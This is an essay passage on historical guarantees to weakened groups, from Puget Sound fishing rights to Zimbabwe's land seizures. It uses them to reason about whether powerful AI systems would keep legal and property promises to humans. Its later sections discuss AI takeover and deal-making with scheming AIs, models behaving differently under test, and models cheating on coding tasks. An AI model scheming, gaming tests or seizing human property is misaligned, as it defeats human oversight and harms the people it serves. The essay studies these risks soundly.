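These percentages are imprecise. The historical maps include a whole county even if a tribe used only part of it, which exaggerates the loss. Today's total includes large areas of Oklahoma where most of the land belongs to other people, which understates it. Even if the historical areas are twice as large as they should be, the average tribe with any land left has kept only about 5 percent of what it had.

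But tribes signed away much of the land in treaties that the government then honoured. Spirling found that the terms of these treaties were already getting harsher in the 1820s. Enforcing a bad treaty in court doesn't help the weaker party much.

### How an old promise regained its force

The best example of a revival comes from the salmon rivers of Washington State. In the mid-1850s the territory's governor, Isaac Stevens, persuaded the tribes around Puget Sound to give up most of their land. In return he promised they could keep fishing in their usual places "in common with all citizens of the Territory". Salmon seemed inexhaustible and few settlers fished, so the promise was easy to make. Then the first cannery opened in 1877, and by the early 1900s commercial boats were catching most of the salmon before they reached the rivers where the tribes fished. As the salmon declined, the state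 closed the rivers to protect those that were left. By the early 1970s the tribes were catching about 5 percent of the salmon, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Words "in common with" pivotal to Judge Boldt ruling*.

The promise was still law, however. When Congress stopped making treaties with Indians in 1871, the same statute kept existing treaties valid. Congress could have cancelled them all, but had little reason to at the time.

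The tribes had also survived as organised groups that could bring claims under the treaties. Their members had learned from their grandparents what Stevens promised, and they kept fishing in defiance of state rules. But elsewhere, beginning in 1953, Congress withdrew federal recognition from more than a hundred tribes under a policy it called termination.

The tribes also needed lawyers and allies. In 1964 they began holding "fish-ins", public acts of illegal fishing modelled on the sit-ins of the civil rights movement. In September 1970 police in Tacoma tear-gassed a fishing camp and arrested more than 60 people, including children. A federal prosecutor was there as an observer, and nine days later he sued the state on the tribes' behalf, according to Puget Soundkeeper's *Tribal Treaty Rights and Salmon* (2024). Two months before the lawsuit, President Richard Nixon told Congress that Indians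 should run their own affairs. A hostile government can cut off this kind of help. From 1927 to 1951 it was an offence in Canada to raise money for Indian land claims without official permission.

The case went to a federal judge, George Boldt, who had to decide what "in common with" meant. The state thought the phrase gave Indians only the right to fish under the same rules as everyone else. In 1974 Boldt applied the principle that Marshall had used for the Cherokees, and asked what the tribes would have understood. Stevens had negotiated through Chinook Jargon, a trade language of only a few hundred words that was ill-suited to fine legal distinctions. Boldt found no sign that the tribes had meant to limit their fishing. Using a dictionary, he concluded that "in common with" meant "sharing equally", and awarded them up to half of the catch. That was generous, since people who own something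 in common often have unequal shares.

Finally, the state had to obey. Many non-Indian fishermen broke the new rules, and in 1977 Washington's own supreme court struck down the regulations that would have divided the catch. The court held that the fisheries department could use its rules to conserve fish but not to correct social imbalances, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Ass'n v. Tollefson* summarises. Boldt then took over managing the fishery himself. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld almost all of his ruling, though it limited the tribes to what they needed for "a moderate living", as the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Washington* explains. Nobody has used that limit to reduce the tribes' share. The state and the tribes now manage the salmon together, and in the 1990s the courts extended the half share to most shellfish.

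Georgia had also defied a federal court over Indian rights and got its way. By the 1970s the federal government had strong reasons of its own to make a state comply. It had spent two decades forcing southern states to accept court orders on racial segregation, and its authority would have suffered if Washington State could ignore a judge. The federal government also lost little by obeying Boldt, because the fishermen of one state bore most of the loss. It bought boats and licences from some of them to get them to leave the industry.

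### A century of waiting for the Black Hills

The federal government supported the tribes in the salmon case, but the Sioux had to sue it. They had won the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 through a war that their chief Red Cloud led against settlers and soldiers on their land. The treaty reserved the Black Hills for them, and again no sale was valid unless three quarters of the men signed.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. The army turned prospectors away at first, but in November 1875 President Ulysses Grant secretly told it to stop doing so. The government offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, and their leaders asked for $70 million. In 1876 Congress cut off the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the land. The army had taken the horses and guns of those who surrendered, so they could not feed themselves by hunting. Only about 10 percent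 of the Sioux men signed the agreement, but Congress passed it into law in 1877.

The Sioux could not sue at first, because Congress allowed no general way for tribes to bring treaty claims. In 1920 it passed a special law letting them sue, but a court dismissed their case in 1942. In 1946 Congress created a commission to hear all tribes' claims, partly to settle them before ending its responsibility for the tribes. The Sioux lost there too, got the case reopened, and won in 1974. A court then held that the 1942 dismissal barred most of their claim, and in 1978 Congress removed that obstacle.

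In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $105 million for the Black Hills, made up of their 1877 value of $17.1 million plus interest. Unlike in 1903, the Court refused to presume that Congress had acted in good faith and required judges to look at what actually happened. But it left Congress free to take tribal land as long as it pays. The Sioux want the hills and have refused the money, which had grown to more than $2 billion by the time Weaver introduced the case for students in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

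So the Sioux won only because Congress let them sue in 1920, in 1946 and again in 1978.

### A reservation that nobody had abolished

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Creek Nation regained a measure of self-government when the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that its reservation still existed for the purposes of criminal law (SCOTUSblog, *McGirt v. Oklahoma*). The United States had promised the Creeks the reservation in the 1830s, when it forced them out of the South-East. Congress later divided up the land, let settlers buy it and stripped the Creek government of most of its powers, but it never passed a law ending the reservation. The case concerned Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom Oklahoma had convicted of a sex offence against a child. Under federal law, a state can't try an Indian for a major crime committed on a reservation, and McGirt argued that his crime took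 place on the Creek reservation.

Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to neighbouring tribes. According to The ALI Adviser, their reservations together cover about 19 million acres, or most of the eastern half of the state. The tribes regained some self-government over this land but got no property back, so homeowners in Tulsa kept their houses and most of the land still belongs to other people.

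Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority, died two months later, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. The treaties had not changed when the Court, again by five to four, ruled in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022) that the state could prosecute non-Indians who commit crimes against Indians on reservations. The majority wrote that courts had long ago abandoned the view, which it traced to *Worcester*, that Indian country was separate from the surrounding state.

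The next year, in *Haaland v. Brackeen*, the Court voted seven to two to uphold the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which gives Native families priority in adopting Native children. Congress had passed the act after surveys found that agencies had removed roughly a quarter to a third of Native children from their homes. The Court relied on Congress's broad power over Indian affairs, which it had also cited in ruling against Lone Wolf. Whether that power helps or harms tribes depends on how Congress uses it. A week later the Court held, five to four, that the government's 1868 treaty with the Navajo did not require it to help them secure water for their reservation.

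Results since then have been mixed. In July 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court held that a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still owed state income tax, because *McGirt* was about crime. The same month, the Creek Nation's own highest court ordered the Nation to keep a promise it had made in a treaty of 1866, to accept as citizens the Black people Creeks had enslaved and their descendants. The Nation had excluded most of the descendants in 1979. In this case the Nation was the stronger party, and its lawyers and judges took the same treaty seriously when it required something of the Nation.

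Promises made outside treaties and statutes are easier to withdraw. In June 2025 President Donald Trump needed only a memorandum to cancel a 2023 agreement with four Columbia River tribes to restore salmon. Suing can also antagonise the government. The Miccosukee of Florida joined a lawsuit against an immigration detention centre in the Everglades. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a bill that would have protected one of their villages from flooding, and complained that the tribe had obstructed his immigration policy. The House of Representatives failed to override the veto in January 2026.

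### Two texts in New Zealand

In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, Māori chiefs and the British Crown agreed to two different texts. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they gave up *kāwanatanga* and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures. Missionaries had coined *kāwanatanga* from the word "governor". About 500 chiefs signed, nearly all of them the Māori text, and many probably thought they were letting the British govern the settlers.

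For more than a century, the difference between the two texts had little practical effect because courts would not enforce either one. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity", reasoning that Māori had no government capable of making one. When the Māori King travelled to London in 1884 to ask Queen Victoria for help, British ministers referred him back to the colonial government he was complaining about.

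Māori kept petitioning and protesting. In 1975, as thousands of them marched down the North Island over the loss of their land, Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty. The Tribunal considers both the Māori and English texts. Most of its findings are only recommendations, and at first it could not look at anything that had happened before 1975. In 1985 Parliament let it hear claims dating back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring state land to new companies until it had protected Māori claims. The court could do this because Parliament had written the treaty's "principles" into the law on those companies.

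After that, governments began to settle historical claims. In 1995 the Waikato tribes, whose land the Crown had confiscated in the 1860s, received an apology and NZ$170 million in land and money. A common estimate put their loss at about $12 billion, so they recovered around 1.4 percent. Estimates for the settlements as a whole are usually between 1 and 2 percent of what was lost. Both sides know that the payments don't match the losses. The tribes accepted partly because the government had decided roughly what it would spend before it negotiated with most of them, and a court was unlikely to give them more.

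In 2024 ACT, a small party in the governing coalition, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill that would have redefined the principles to leave Māori few rights as Māori. More than 40,000 people protested outside Parliament, and about 90 percent of some 300,000 written submissions opposed the bill. Parliament rejected it in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11. Māori have their own seats in Parliament, but the bill failed mainly because ACT's two coalition partners would support it only at its first stage.

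But six months later, in October 2025, the same Parliament made it harder for Māori to prove customary rights to the coast and overturned several court decisions in their favour. New Zealand's courts can't strike down a statute, so Māori couldn't get the law overturned there. Their treaty rights depend on Parliament about as much as the Kiowa's depended on Congress.

### If AI systems draft and judge the law

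These revivals needed judges who would rule against their own side, and governments that relied on the same courts for other things. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) examines how AI could change both. Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to the law in practice, since their actions can break it, and to use it by signing contracts and going to court. He also expects them to increasingly write, interpret and enforce it.

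Powerful AI systems that use the law have a reason to maintain reliable courts. One that pays for data, for example, needs some way to get its money back if the data never arrives. Humans might benefit from the same courts. But the United States of 1903 depended heavily on contracts and property deeds, and its Supreme Court still ruled that Congress could break its treaty with the Kiowa. The ruling applied only to Indians, as wards of the government, so it didn't frighten investors. AI systems could create a similar legal category for humans, perhaps also in the name of protecting them, and still keep their promises to each other.

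Some governments already use AI to make law. Kolt cites a Brazilian city that used it to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has announced plans to do the same nationally. Some American judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions. The AI company Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. The humans working on it could reject the models' suggestions, but Kolt points out that an AI that writes its own rules may make them lenient.

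He also warns of a "legal monoculture". If the AI that drafts a statute and the AI that judges cases under it are built on the same model, they will probably share its values and blind spots. The five-to-four rulings on Oklahoma show how much a weaker party can gain from judges who disagree. A court of near-identical judges would be more predictable, but if it were wrong about humans, humans could not expect a different panel to rule better.

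AI enforcement could end a dispute before it reached a court. Human police miss most minor offences. Kolt fears that AI could catch and punish all of them, so that people who wanted to challenge a law would face penalties before a judge heard their case. The tribes of Puget Sound fished illegally for decades. If the state could have seized every net on the first day, they might well have given up long before 1970.

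AI systems may also write laws that humans can't understand, or change them faster than anyone can read them. Humans would then be roughly where the Cherokee chiefs were in 1785. A useful precaution would be to require courts to read any doubtful term in an agreement between humans and AI as the humans understood it. But this would help only if judges were willing to apply the rule. The Supreme Court already had it when it ruled against Lone Wolf in 1903.

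Kolt doubts that punishment will keep very capable AI systems within the law, because humans may be unable to disable them. He is more interested in systems that accept the law as a standard for their conduct, a goal that he and others call legal alignment. This is very hard to verify, since AI models often recognise tests and behave differently during them. Even complete legal alignment might not protect humans. Once the Supreme Court had ruled, what Congress did to the Kiowa was legal. An AI that would never break a law could do the same to humans if it, or systems like it, controlled the law.

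Humans might also be unable to wait as long as the tribes did. The Sioux waited 103 years for their award, and everyone who lost the Black Hills as an adult was dead by then. Humans could avoid some of this delay. Judges took a long time over the Sioux case, but for more than forty of those years the Sioux had no court to go to. AI judges could hear a case in minutes, so humans would mainly need a right to sue that AI systems could not withdraw.

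Delay would be much more damaging in a fast-growing economy. Between 1877 and 1980, simple interest at 5 percent made the Sioux award about six times larger, while the American economy, measured in dollars, grew roughly 300 times larger. Suppose AI doubles the size of the economy every year, and AI systems take property from humans worth 1 percent of it. If a court orders them to pay ten years later with the same interest, the award will be one and a half times the property's original value, but the economy will be about 1,000 times larger. Humans would get about 0.0015 percent of the economy at that time. That might still buy plenty of food and medicine, if those had become cheap, but it would buy back very little land.

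## Guarantees negotiated before power changes hands

Most American Indian nations signed their treaties after they had begun to lose ground. Some ruling groups instead saw that they were about to lose power and wrote the terms while they still governed. Humans are in roughly that position with AI, so these settlements are the closest historical parallel to what people could do now. They are uncomfortable models, because the groups that wrote them include a military dictatorship and two white minorities that had ruled Black majorities. Whether those groups deserved to keep anything is a separate question from why the terms held or failed.

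### The Indian princes

When Britain left India in August 1947, more than 560 princes still ruled about two fifths of the territory. Britain's authority over them lapsed, so they could legally have tried to become independent, but most had little chance of succeeding. Nearly all agreed to join India. The Indian army took Hyderabad, the most populous state, in 1948. Over the next year or so the princes gave up their governments altogether. In return India promised them their titles, private property and a yearly tax-free payment called the privy purse. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses, which ranged from 192 rupees to several million.

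By 1970 the purses made up less than 1 percent of the central government's spending, but Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, wanted to end them as a relic of inequality. Her constitutional amendment passed the lower house but failed in the upper house, where the vote of 149 to 75 was one short of two thirds. The president immediately withdrew recognition from every prince, which would have stopped the payments. In December the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Gandhi called an early election, her party won 352 of 518 seats, and by the end of 1971 she had passed an amendment abolishing the purses.

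The constitution therefore protected the princes twice in four months, and this gained them one more year. The purses cost little but were still abolished, because hardly anyone outside a few hundred families would miss them and Gandhi won votes by attacking them. That should worry anyone who expects AI systems to leave humans a small share only because doing so would take few resources. But the princes kept their palaces and other private property, and by then some had become hoteliers, diplomats or members of parliament.

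### Seats and farms in Zimbabwe

In 1979 white people were about 3 percent of the population of Rhodesia, and some 6,000 white farmers held around 40 percent of its land. At the Lancaster House talks in London, which ended that December, the Rhodesian government and the guerrilla movements fighting it agreed on a constitution for an independent Zimbabwe. It reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white members, and for seven years only a unanimous vote of the house could remove those seats. For ten years, changing the article on property also required a unanimous vote. The state could take underused farmland for resettlement, but it had to pay promptly and in full, and the owner could take the money abroad.

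Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, a few months after the seven years ended. The protection for land ran out in 1990, and new laws soon made it easier for the government to take farms. Yet it took fairly few for most of the 1990s. White-owned farms earned much of the country's foreign currency, and the government relied on foreign lenders who disliked seizures.

In February 2000 Zimbabwean voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take land without paying for it. President Robert Mugabe now faced an opposition party that could beat him and that many white farmers supported. Within weeks, veterans of the independence war were occupying farms with the government's encouragement. The police ignored a High Court order to remove them. Parliament then changed the constitution so that the state owed nothing for the land itself, and in 2005 it took away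 owners' right to contest the seizures in court. Of roughly 4,500 white farmers, a few hundred stayed on their land. The economy shrank by more than a third between 2000 and 2008.

The Lancaster House guarantee expired in 1990, so it can't have protected the farms during the rest of the decade. A better explanation is that the farms were useful to a government that felt secure. This also explains why the protection ended so abruptly in 2000, when Mugabe, like Amin in 1972, needed something he could hand out quickly.

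### South Africa's property clause

White South Africans negotiated from greater strength because they still controlled a powerful army and most of the country's capital. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader and a strategist of the African National Congress (ANC), proposed offering them "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire. The interim constitution of 1993 gave every party with at least 5 percent of the seats a share of the cabinet for five years, and it protected the jobs and pensions of existing officials. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela, but his party left the government after two years.

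The property clause had no expiry date and is still in force. South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) quotes it in full. Under the clause, the state may expropriate property only for a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform, and compensation must be "just and equitable". The five factors listed for setting the amount include market value and the history of how the owner acquired the property. South African owners got a weaker promise than Zimbabwe's farmers did, but it has lasted three times as long. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, who are less than a tenth of the population, held 72 percent of the farmland owned by individuals.

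In December 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation won only 204 of the 267 votes it needed in the National Assembly. The ANC then relied on an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which lists situations in which it "may be just and equitable" to pay nothing for land. These include when the owner has abandoned the land, or isn't using it and is holding it mainly until its price rises. The state must first try to buy the property on reasonable terms, and an owner can ask a court to decide the amount. The lawyer Tembeka Ngcukaitobi points out in *Expropriation Act* (2025) that President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Act in December 2024 but set no date for it to take effect. It was still not in operation in mid-2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

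Three judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument about the Act in August 2026. The lobby group AfriForum mainly attacks the provisions that allow expropriation without compensation, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* (2026). Another challenger, the Democratic Alliance, belongs to the governing coalition (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). Dean Macpherson, the minister who would apply the Act, is from the same party. In January 2025 he said there would be no expropriation without compensation on his watch (Jacaranda FM, *Macpherson*). In court he took no position and said he would accept the ruling, and one judge suspected that this was a political choice (Bandla, *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case*, 2026). The judges had apparently not ruled by early December.

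### Chile's slow repeal

General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship gave Chile a new constitution in 1980. Eight years later he lost a referendum on whether he should stay in office, and an elected government took over in March 1990. Its parties had won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate. But the constitution added nine appointed senators, whom the outgoing regime had chosen, so the right could muster 25 of the 47 votes. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life.

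The electoral system protected the right less visibly. Each district elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it got at least twice as many votes as the next one. If one coalition won 65 percent and the other 35 percent, each took one seat. A bloc with little more than a third of the vote could therefore hold half of Congress and prevent changes to the constitution.

Congress abolished the appointed seats in 2005. By then, elected presidents of the centre-left had influenced a round of appointments, and one of them had become a senator for life, so the right had much less reason to defend the arrangement. The electoral system lasted until 2015. The constitution is still in force, though with many amendments, because voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

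| Protection | In force | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian privy purses | 1950–1971 | 22 | Amendment after a landslide election |
| Reserved seats in Zimbabwe | 1980–1987 | 7 | Parliament's vote once the guarantee expired |
| Protected farmland in Zimbabwe | 1980–1990 | 10 | Expiry; mass seizures followed from 2000 |
| Cabinet seats in South Africa | 1994–1996 | 2 | De Klerk's party left early |
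| South Africa's property clause | since 1994 | 32 so far | Still in force |
| Appointed senators in Chile | 1990–2006 | 16 | Reform that the right accepted |
| Chile's electoral system | 1990–2015 | 25 | Reform by a centre-left majority |

### How common such terms are

Outgoing rulers often write the rules for their successors. In *How flawed constitutions undermine democracy*, the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy since 1800. In 80 of them, or 66 percent, the new democracy inherited a constitution from the authoritarian government before it. The two authors' book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, lists the tools those governments used: electoral systems, appointed legislators, federalism, legal immunity, the design of constitutional courts and high thresholds for amendment. Chile had nearly all of these. Albertus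 and Menaldo find that democracies with inherited constitutions tend to redistribute less income, and that their former rulers are less likely to end up in prison or exile.

The measure sorts democracies only by where their constitution came from, so it can't show how much any particular clause protected anyone. South Africa, the book's opening example, is hard to classify because an elected assembly wrote the final constitution of 1996 but had to follow principles the parties had agreed beforehand. An old elite strong enough to write the constitution may also have been strong enough to keep its wealth without one.

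Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. In their early figures, published in the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), the average was 16 years worldwide and about 10 in Africa. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution with even odds of lasting nineteen years would have a 16 percent chance of lasting fifty, the term China promised Hong Kong. In practice many constitutions end very early, so one that survives its first decade has better odds than this.

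They identify wars, economic crises and ambitious presidents as the main threats, and constitutions last longer if many groups helped to write them, if they are detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. But easy amendment also makes it easier to remove the guarantees a departing elite negotiated. India's constitution has lasted since 1950 partly because parliament can amend it, and parliament used an amendment to abolish the princes' purses. Chile's constitution has remained in force for twenty years after the dictator's provision for appointed senators ended. A guarantee can also outlast the document that first contained it, as South Africa's property clause did when the 1996 constitution replaced the interim one.

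### Which guarantees lasted

The purse was the easiest of these protections to remove, because the government only had to stop paying. Taking a farm requires someone to go there, and taking a company's capital is harder still if the owners can move it first. In the late 1990s several of South Africa's biggest firms, including Anglo American and South African Breweries, moved their main share listings to London. A government that wanted investment had to consider which companies might leave next. Owners can't move farmland, but South African banks had lent heavily against it, so mass seizures would have damaged the banks too.

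South Africa's new rulers also came to benefit from the old rules. Government policy pushed companies to sell shares to Black investors, many of whom had ANC connections. Ramaphosa, the party's chief negotiator in the early 1990s, became one of the country's richest businessmen and later its president. By contrast, few of Gandhi's supporters received privy purses, and few of Mugabe's supporters owned large farms before he gave them land.

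High amendment thresholds mattered less than they might seem to. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC held 279 of the 400 seats, more than two thirds, and still did not amend the property clause. In India the threshold held for a little over a year. Thresholds probably help most when a group can keep winning enough seats to block amendments, as the Chilean right did for decades, aided by an electoral system its own side had designed.

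None of this is strong evidence about causes, because it covers only seven protections in four countries and the helpful features tend to occur together. A group with mobile wealth and powerful allies will negotiate better terms and also have more ways to defend them afterwards. Causes are also hard to separate in larger samples. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, argue that cooperation among political elites when they draft a constitution does more for liberal democracy than direct participation by citizens. But elites who can cooperate on a draft might have respected each other's rights anyway.

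### Terms that humans can write now

Lawmakers could require AI agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their owner or a government tells them to. The law would give agents duties, whether or not it gave them any rights. The proposal is aimed especially at agents that work for governments. Officials who want to abuse their power have needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A perfectly obedient AI would remove that obstacle.

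Like Kolt's legal alignment, this protects humans only as long as they control the content of the law. In Zimbabwe, law-following police would have cleared the occupied farms when the High Court ordered it in March 2000, but they would also have enforced the 2005 amendment.

AI companies also publish specifications for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, prohibits models from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources for themselves. A specification is a little like a constitution that the outgoing side writes for its successor. One large difference is that developers then train the successor to follow it. But the company can change the text whenever it likes. If it revised the document four times a year, and each revision had a 1 percent chance of dropping a term that protects people, the term would have about a 45 percent chance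 of still being there after twenty years.

Ownership rules are another option, and some already exist. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human. Companies could easily satisfy a rule like this with directors who approve whatever their AI systems recommend, and those directors might then have no more influence than Zimbabwe's twenty white members had. The rule would help more if directors could still understand the decisions and stop them. Governments could also spread shares in AI companies widely, so that more people would lose if anyone cancelled them. A monthly payment promised by a government run by AI systems would be much more like a privy purse.

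Humans could also make deals with AI systems directly. In *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider a misaligned AI that is still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Humans would offer to pay it later if it admits its real goals or does honest safety work now. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to the AI, but an attempt has a 5 percent chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails. The attempt is worth 5 on average, so the AI would do better to accept a promised payment worth 10 if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to pay.

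That may be hard to achieve, since developers often deceive models to test them, and a model has few ways to tell a real offer from a test. Developers could help by keeping small promises and by setting aside a channel in which they never lie. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go further and give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, so that an AI could enforce a promise in court.

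In these deals the AI delivers first and humans, who are still in charge, do their part afterwards, so humans only have to worry about whether the AI's help is genuine. A deal in which humans gave up control first and relied on AI systems to respect their property later would have the same weakness as Lancaster House. Fearon's commitment problem would apply fully to such a deal, unless something about the AI systems themselves made them keep their word.

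### Would a superintelligence honour old claims?

Some investors and writers expect that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons or whole galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 post by Simon Lermen, argues against this idea. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that must be backed by force, and a superintelligence would have more force than any government. The Aztecs' gold did them no good once the Spanish arrived. Even an AI that formally respected property could talk people into signing theirs away. If many AI systems agreed to respect each other's property, they would not need to include humans. He adds that a truly benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over.

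The writer Scott Alexander agrees in a reply that a misaligned AI would leave people with nothing, but he thinks existing institutions could realistically survive. Today's models, as far as they are aligned at all, follow the intended spirit of a company's specification. It contains roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker, such as to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. Alexander doubts anyone will have time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrives. If it works, governments and companies will ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and the new order will grow out of the old one. Money could keep its value because the people in charge would have plenty of it and little time to design a substitute. He presents this as one of many possible scenarios.

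Several commenters doubt that models follow their specifications as this scenario requires. One notes that models still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't internalized the rules. Lermen answers that training a model on a document is different from getting the model to understand it, and that neither motivates the model to follow it once it is strong enough to refuse. He also notes that OpenAI instructs models in its specification not to act as enforcers of the law, which makes the specification a poor basis for expecting them to uphold everyone's property.

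The Aztecs are a poor comparison for Alexander's scenario because they had no part in making the Spanish. None of the four outgoing elites could choose their successors' goals either. De Klerk could bargain with the ANC over a property clause, but he couldn't make its members want to keep it. Developers are trying to shape AI's goals, and if they succeed, we can infer little about human property from how briefly the guarantees in India and Zimbabwe lasted. If they fail, human property will probably be less secure than those cases suggest, since Gandhi and Mugabe still had to worry about voters, courts or foreign lenders. Lermen and Alexander therefore disagree mostly about whether training can produce a lasting commitment, which the history of property can't settle.

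Alexander argues that a chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification to make an AI loyal only to himself would have to get the change past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. When a commenter compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Stalin, who filled key posts with loyal followers, Alexander replies that Altman's previous alignment teams kept criticising him, quitting and founding competitors. Others are less reassured. One asks whether a whole company might agree to serve itself at everyone else's expense. Another imagines an executive who quietly keeps the digital key that marks a specification as official, and at the last moment signs a new version and tells the AI that the rules have changed.

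## Property under a shared legal system

Indira Gandhi could cancel the princes' guaranteed payments without alarming many other Indians, because only a few hundred families received them. Ordinary property law covers everyone who owns a house, a share or a bank account, so a government that robs one owner gives the others a reason to worry. This could matter a great deal to humans if AI systems take over all the work, because people would then live either on income from property or on taxes and gifts.

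### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that humans who live among capable robots should care more about the law than about the robots' values. When he asked his students what future robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below them in status. Around the same time, two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He compared the choice to that of someone who has to emigrate. She looks for a country where she can earn a good living, buy things cheaply and not fear robbery, rather than one whose people are short and sickly or whose values she likes in surveys.

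Hanson thinks humans will be like retirees once robots are vastly more capable. Someone choosing a country to retire in cares less about whether anyone there wants her skills, but she still needs the locals to respect her property. If the robots use the same law among themselves as with humans, he expects even a small share of such a rich economy to give people a comfortable life.

The comparison leaves out some protection that real retirees have. A British pensioner in Spain lives among people who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and she can go home if Spaniards turn against her. Humans would have no other country to go to. Their protection would therefore depend heavily on Hanson's condition that the robots use one law for everybody, and he says little about why they would.

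### Why nobody robs Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other forty-nine states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. That is nearly $3,000 for every other American. The other states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is fear. If a majority could take everything from Alaskans, people in Wyoming and Vermont would worry that they could be next. They would work and invest less, so even those who took the wealth would find less to buy with it.

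He expects AI systems to reason the same way about humans, even after human work has become worthless to them, as long as the AI systems also own property they could lose. He therefore wants to let them earn wages and own things. He would start with later systems whose goals stay the same from one task to the next, rather than with models like Claude Opus 4.5, which was current when he wrote.

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants, banned private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two thirds, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin gave up the policy in 1921 and let peasants sell their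 grain again.

The seizures were only one cause of the collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war straight after losing to Germany. The civil war ended at almost the same time as Lenin's retreat, so the recovery doesn't show how much each cause mattered. From 1929, Stalin took the peasants' land. Millions starved, but industrial output grew quickly, and Stalin ruled until he died in 1953 while other people bore most of the losses.

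The Bolsheviks also attacked private property in general. AI systems that took only what humans owned would have reason to keep everyone else's property safe. Germany in the 1930s is a closer parallel to that. The Nazi government drove Jews out of business and took much of what they owned, and the economy kept growing. Most other Germans did not expect the same treatment, and many bought Jewish shops and houses cheaply.

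Assadi draws the opposite lesson from Germany. Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, supported Hitler until the regime began persecuting Christians with Jewish ancestors, including some in his own congregation. The persecution went further than he had expected, but the regime sent him to a concentration camp for opposing it, and non-Jewish Germans who stayed quiet mostly kept their property.

### What a precedent is worth

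Fear of setting a precedent would protect humans if the added risk to whoever robbed them outweighed the gain. Suppose a group of AI systems owns 100 and could seize human assets worth 5. If it leaves humans alone, it keeps its 100. If it robs them, it has 105, but other groups may now think of doing the same to it. If this raises its risk of losing everything by r, it can expect to keep (1 − r) × 105. That is less than 100 if r is above about 4.8 percent, in which case the group should leave humans alone.

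The threshold falls as humans own less. If their assets are worth only 0.1, a tenth of a percentage point is enough, because taking them would bring in almost nothing. The Indian princes were not spared, though this reasoning seems to favour small and harmless groups of owners like them.

The protection depends on whether other AI systems would see the seizure of human property as a precedent. Suppose the group's risk would rise by 20 points if they concluded that nobody's property was safe, but would not rise if they concluded that only humans' property was at risk. If the two conclusions are equally likely, the group's risk rises by 10 points on average, and it should refuse to rob the humans. If the first conclusion has only a one in ten chance, the risk rises by 2 points on average. The group can then expect to keep 102.9, so it should rob them. The protection disappears if everyone believes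 that the seizures will stop at humans.

The group also has no reason to count the harm it does to others. Suppose there are ten such groups, each owning 100, and a seizure by one of them raises everyone's risk by 3 percentage points. That group still comes out about 2 ahead, while the other nine lose a total of 27. The other nine would have good reason to stop it, and Assadi hopes that AI systems would police each other in this way. He says the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land too. Filan, who interviewed him, worries about a chain reaction in which the first seizure makes the next one easier. If each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of starting one, he suggests, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent systems would do so is 39 percent.

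### Where the seizures could stop

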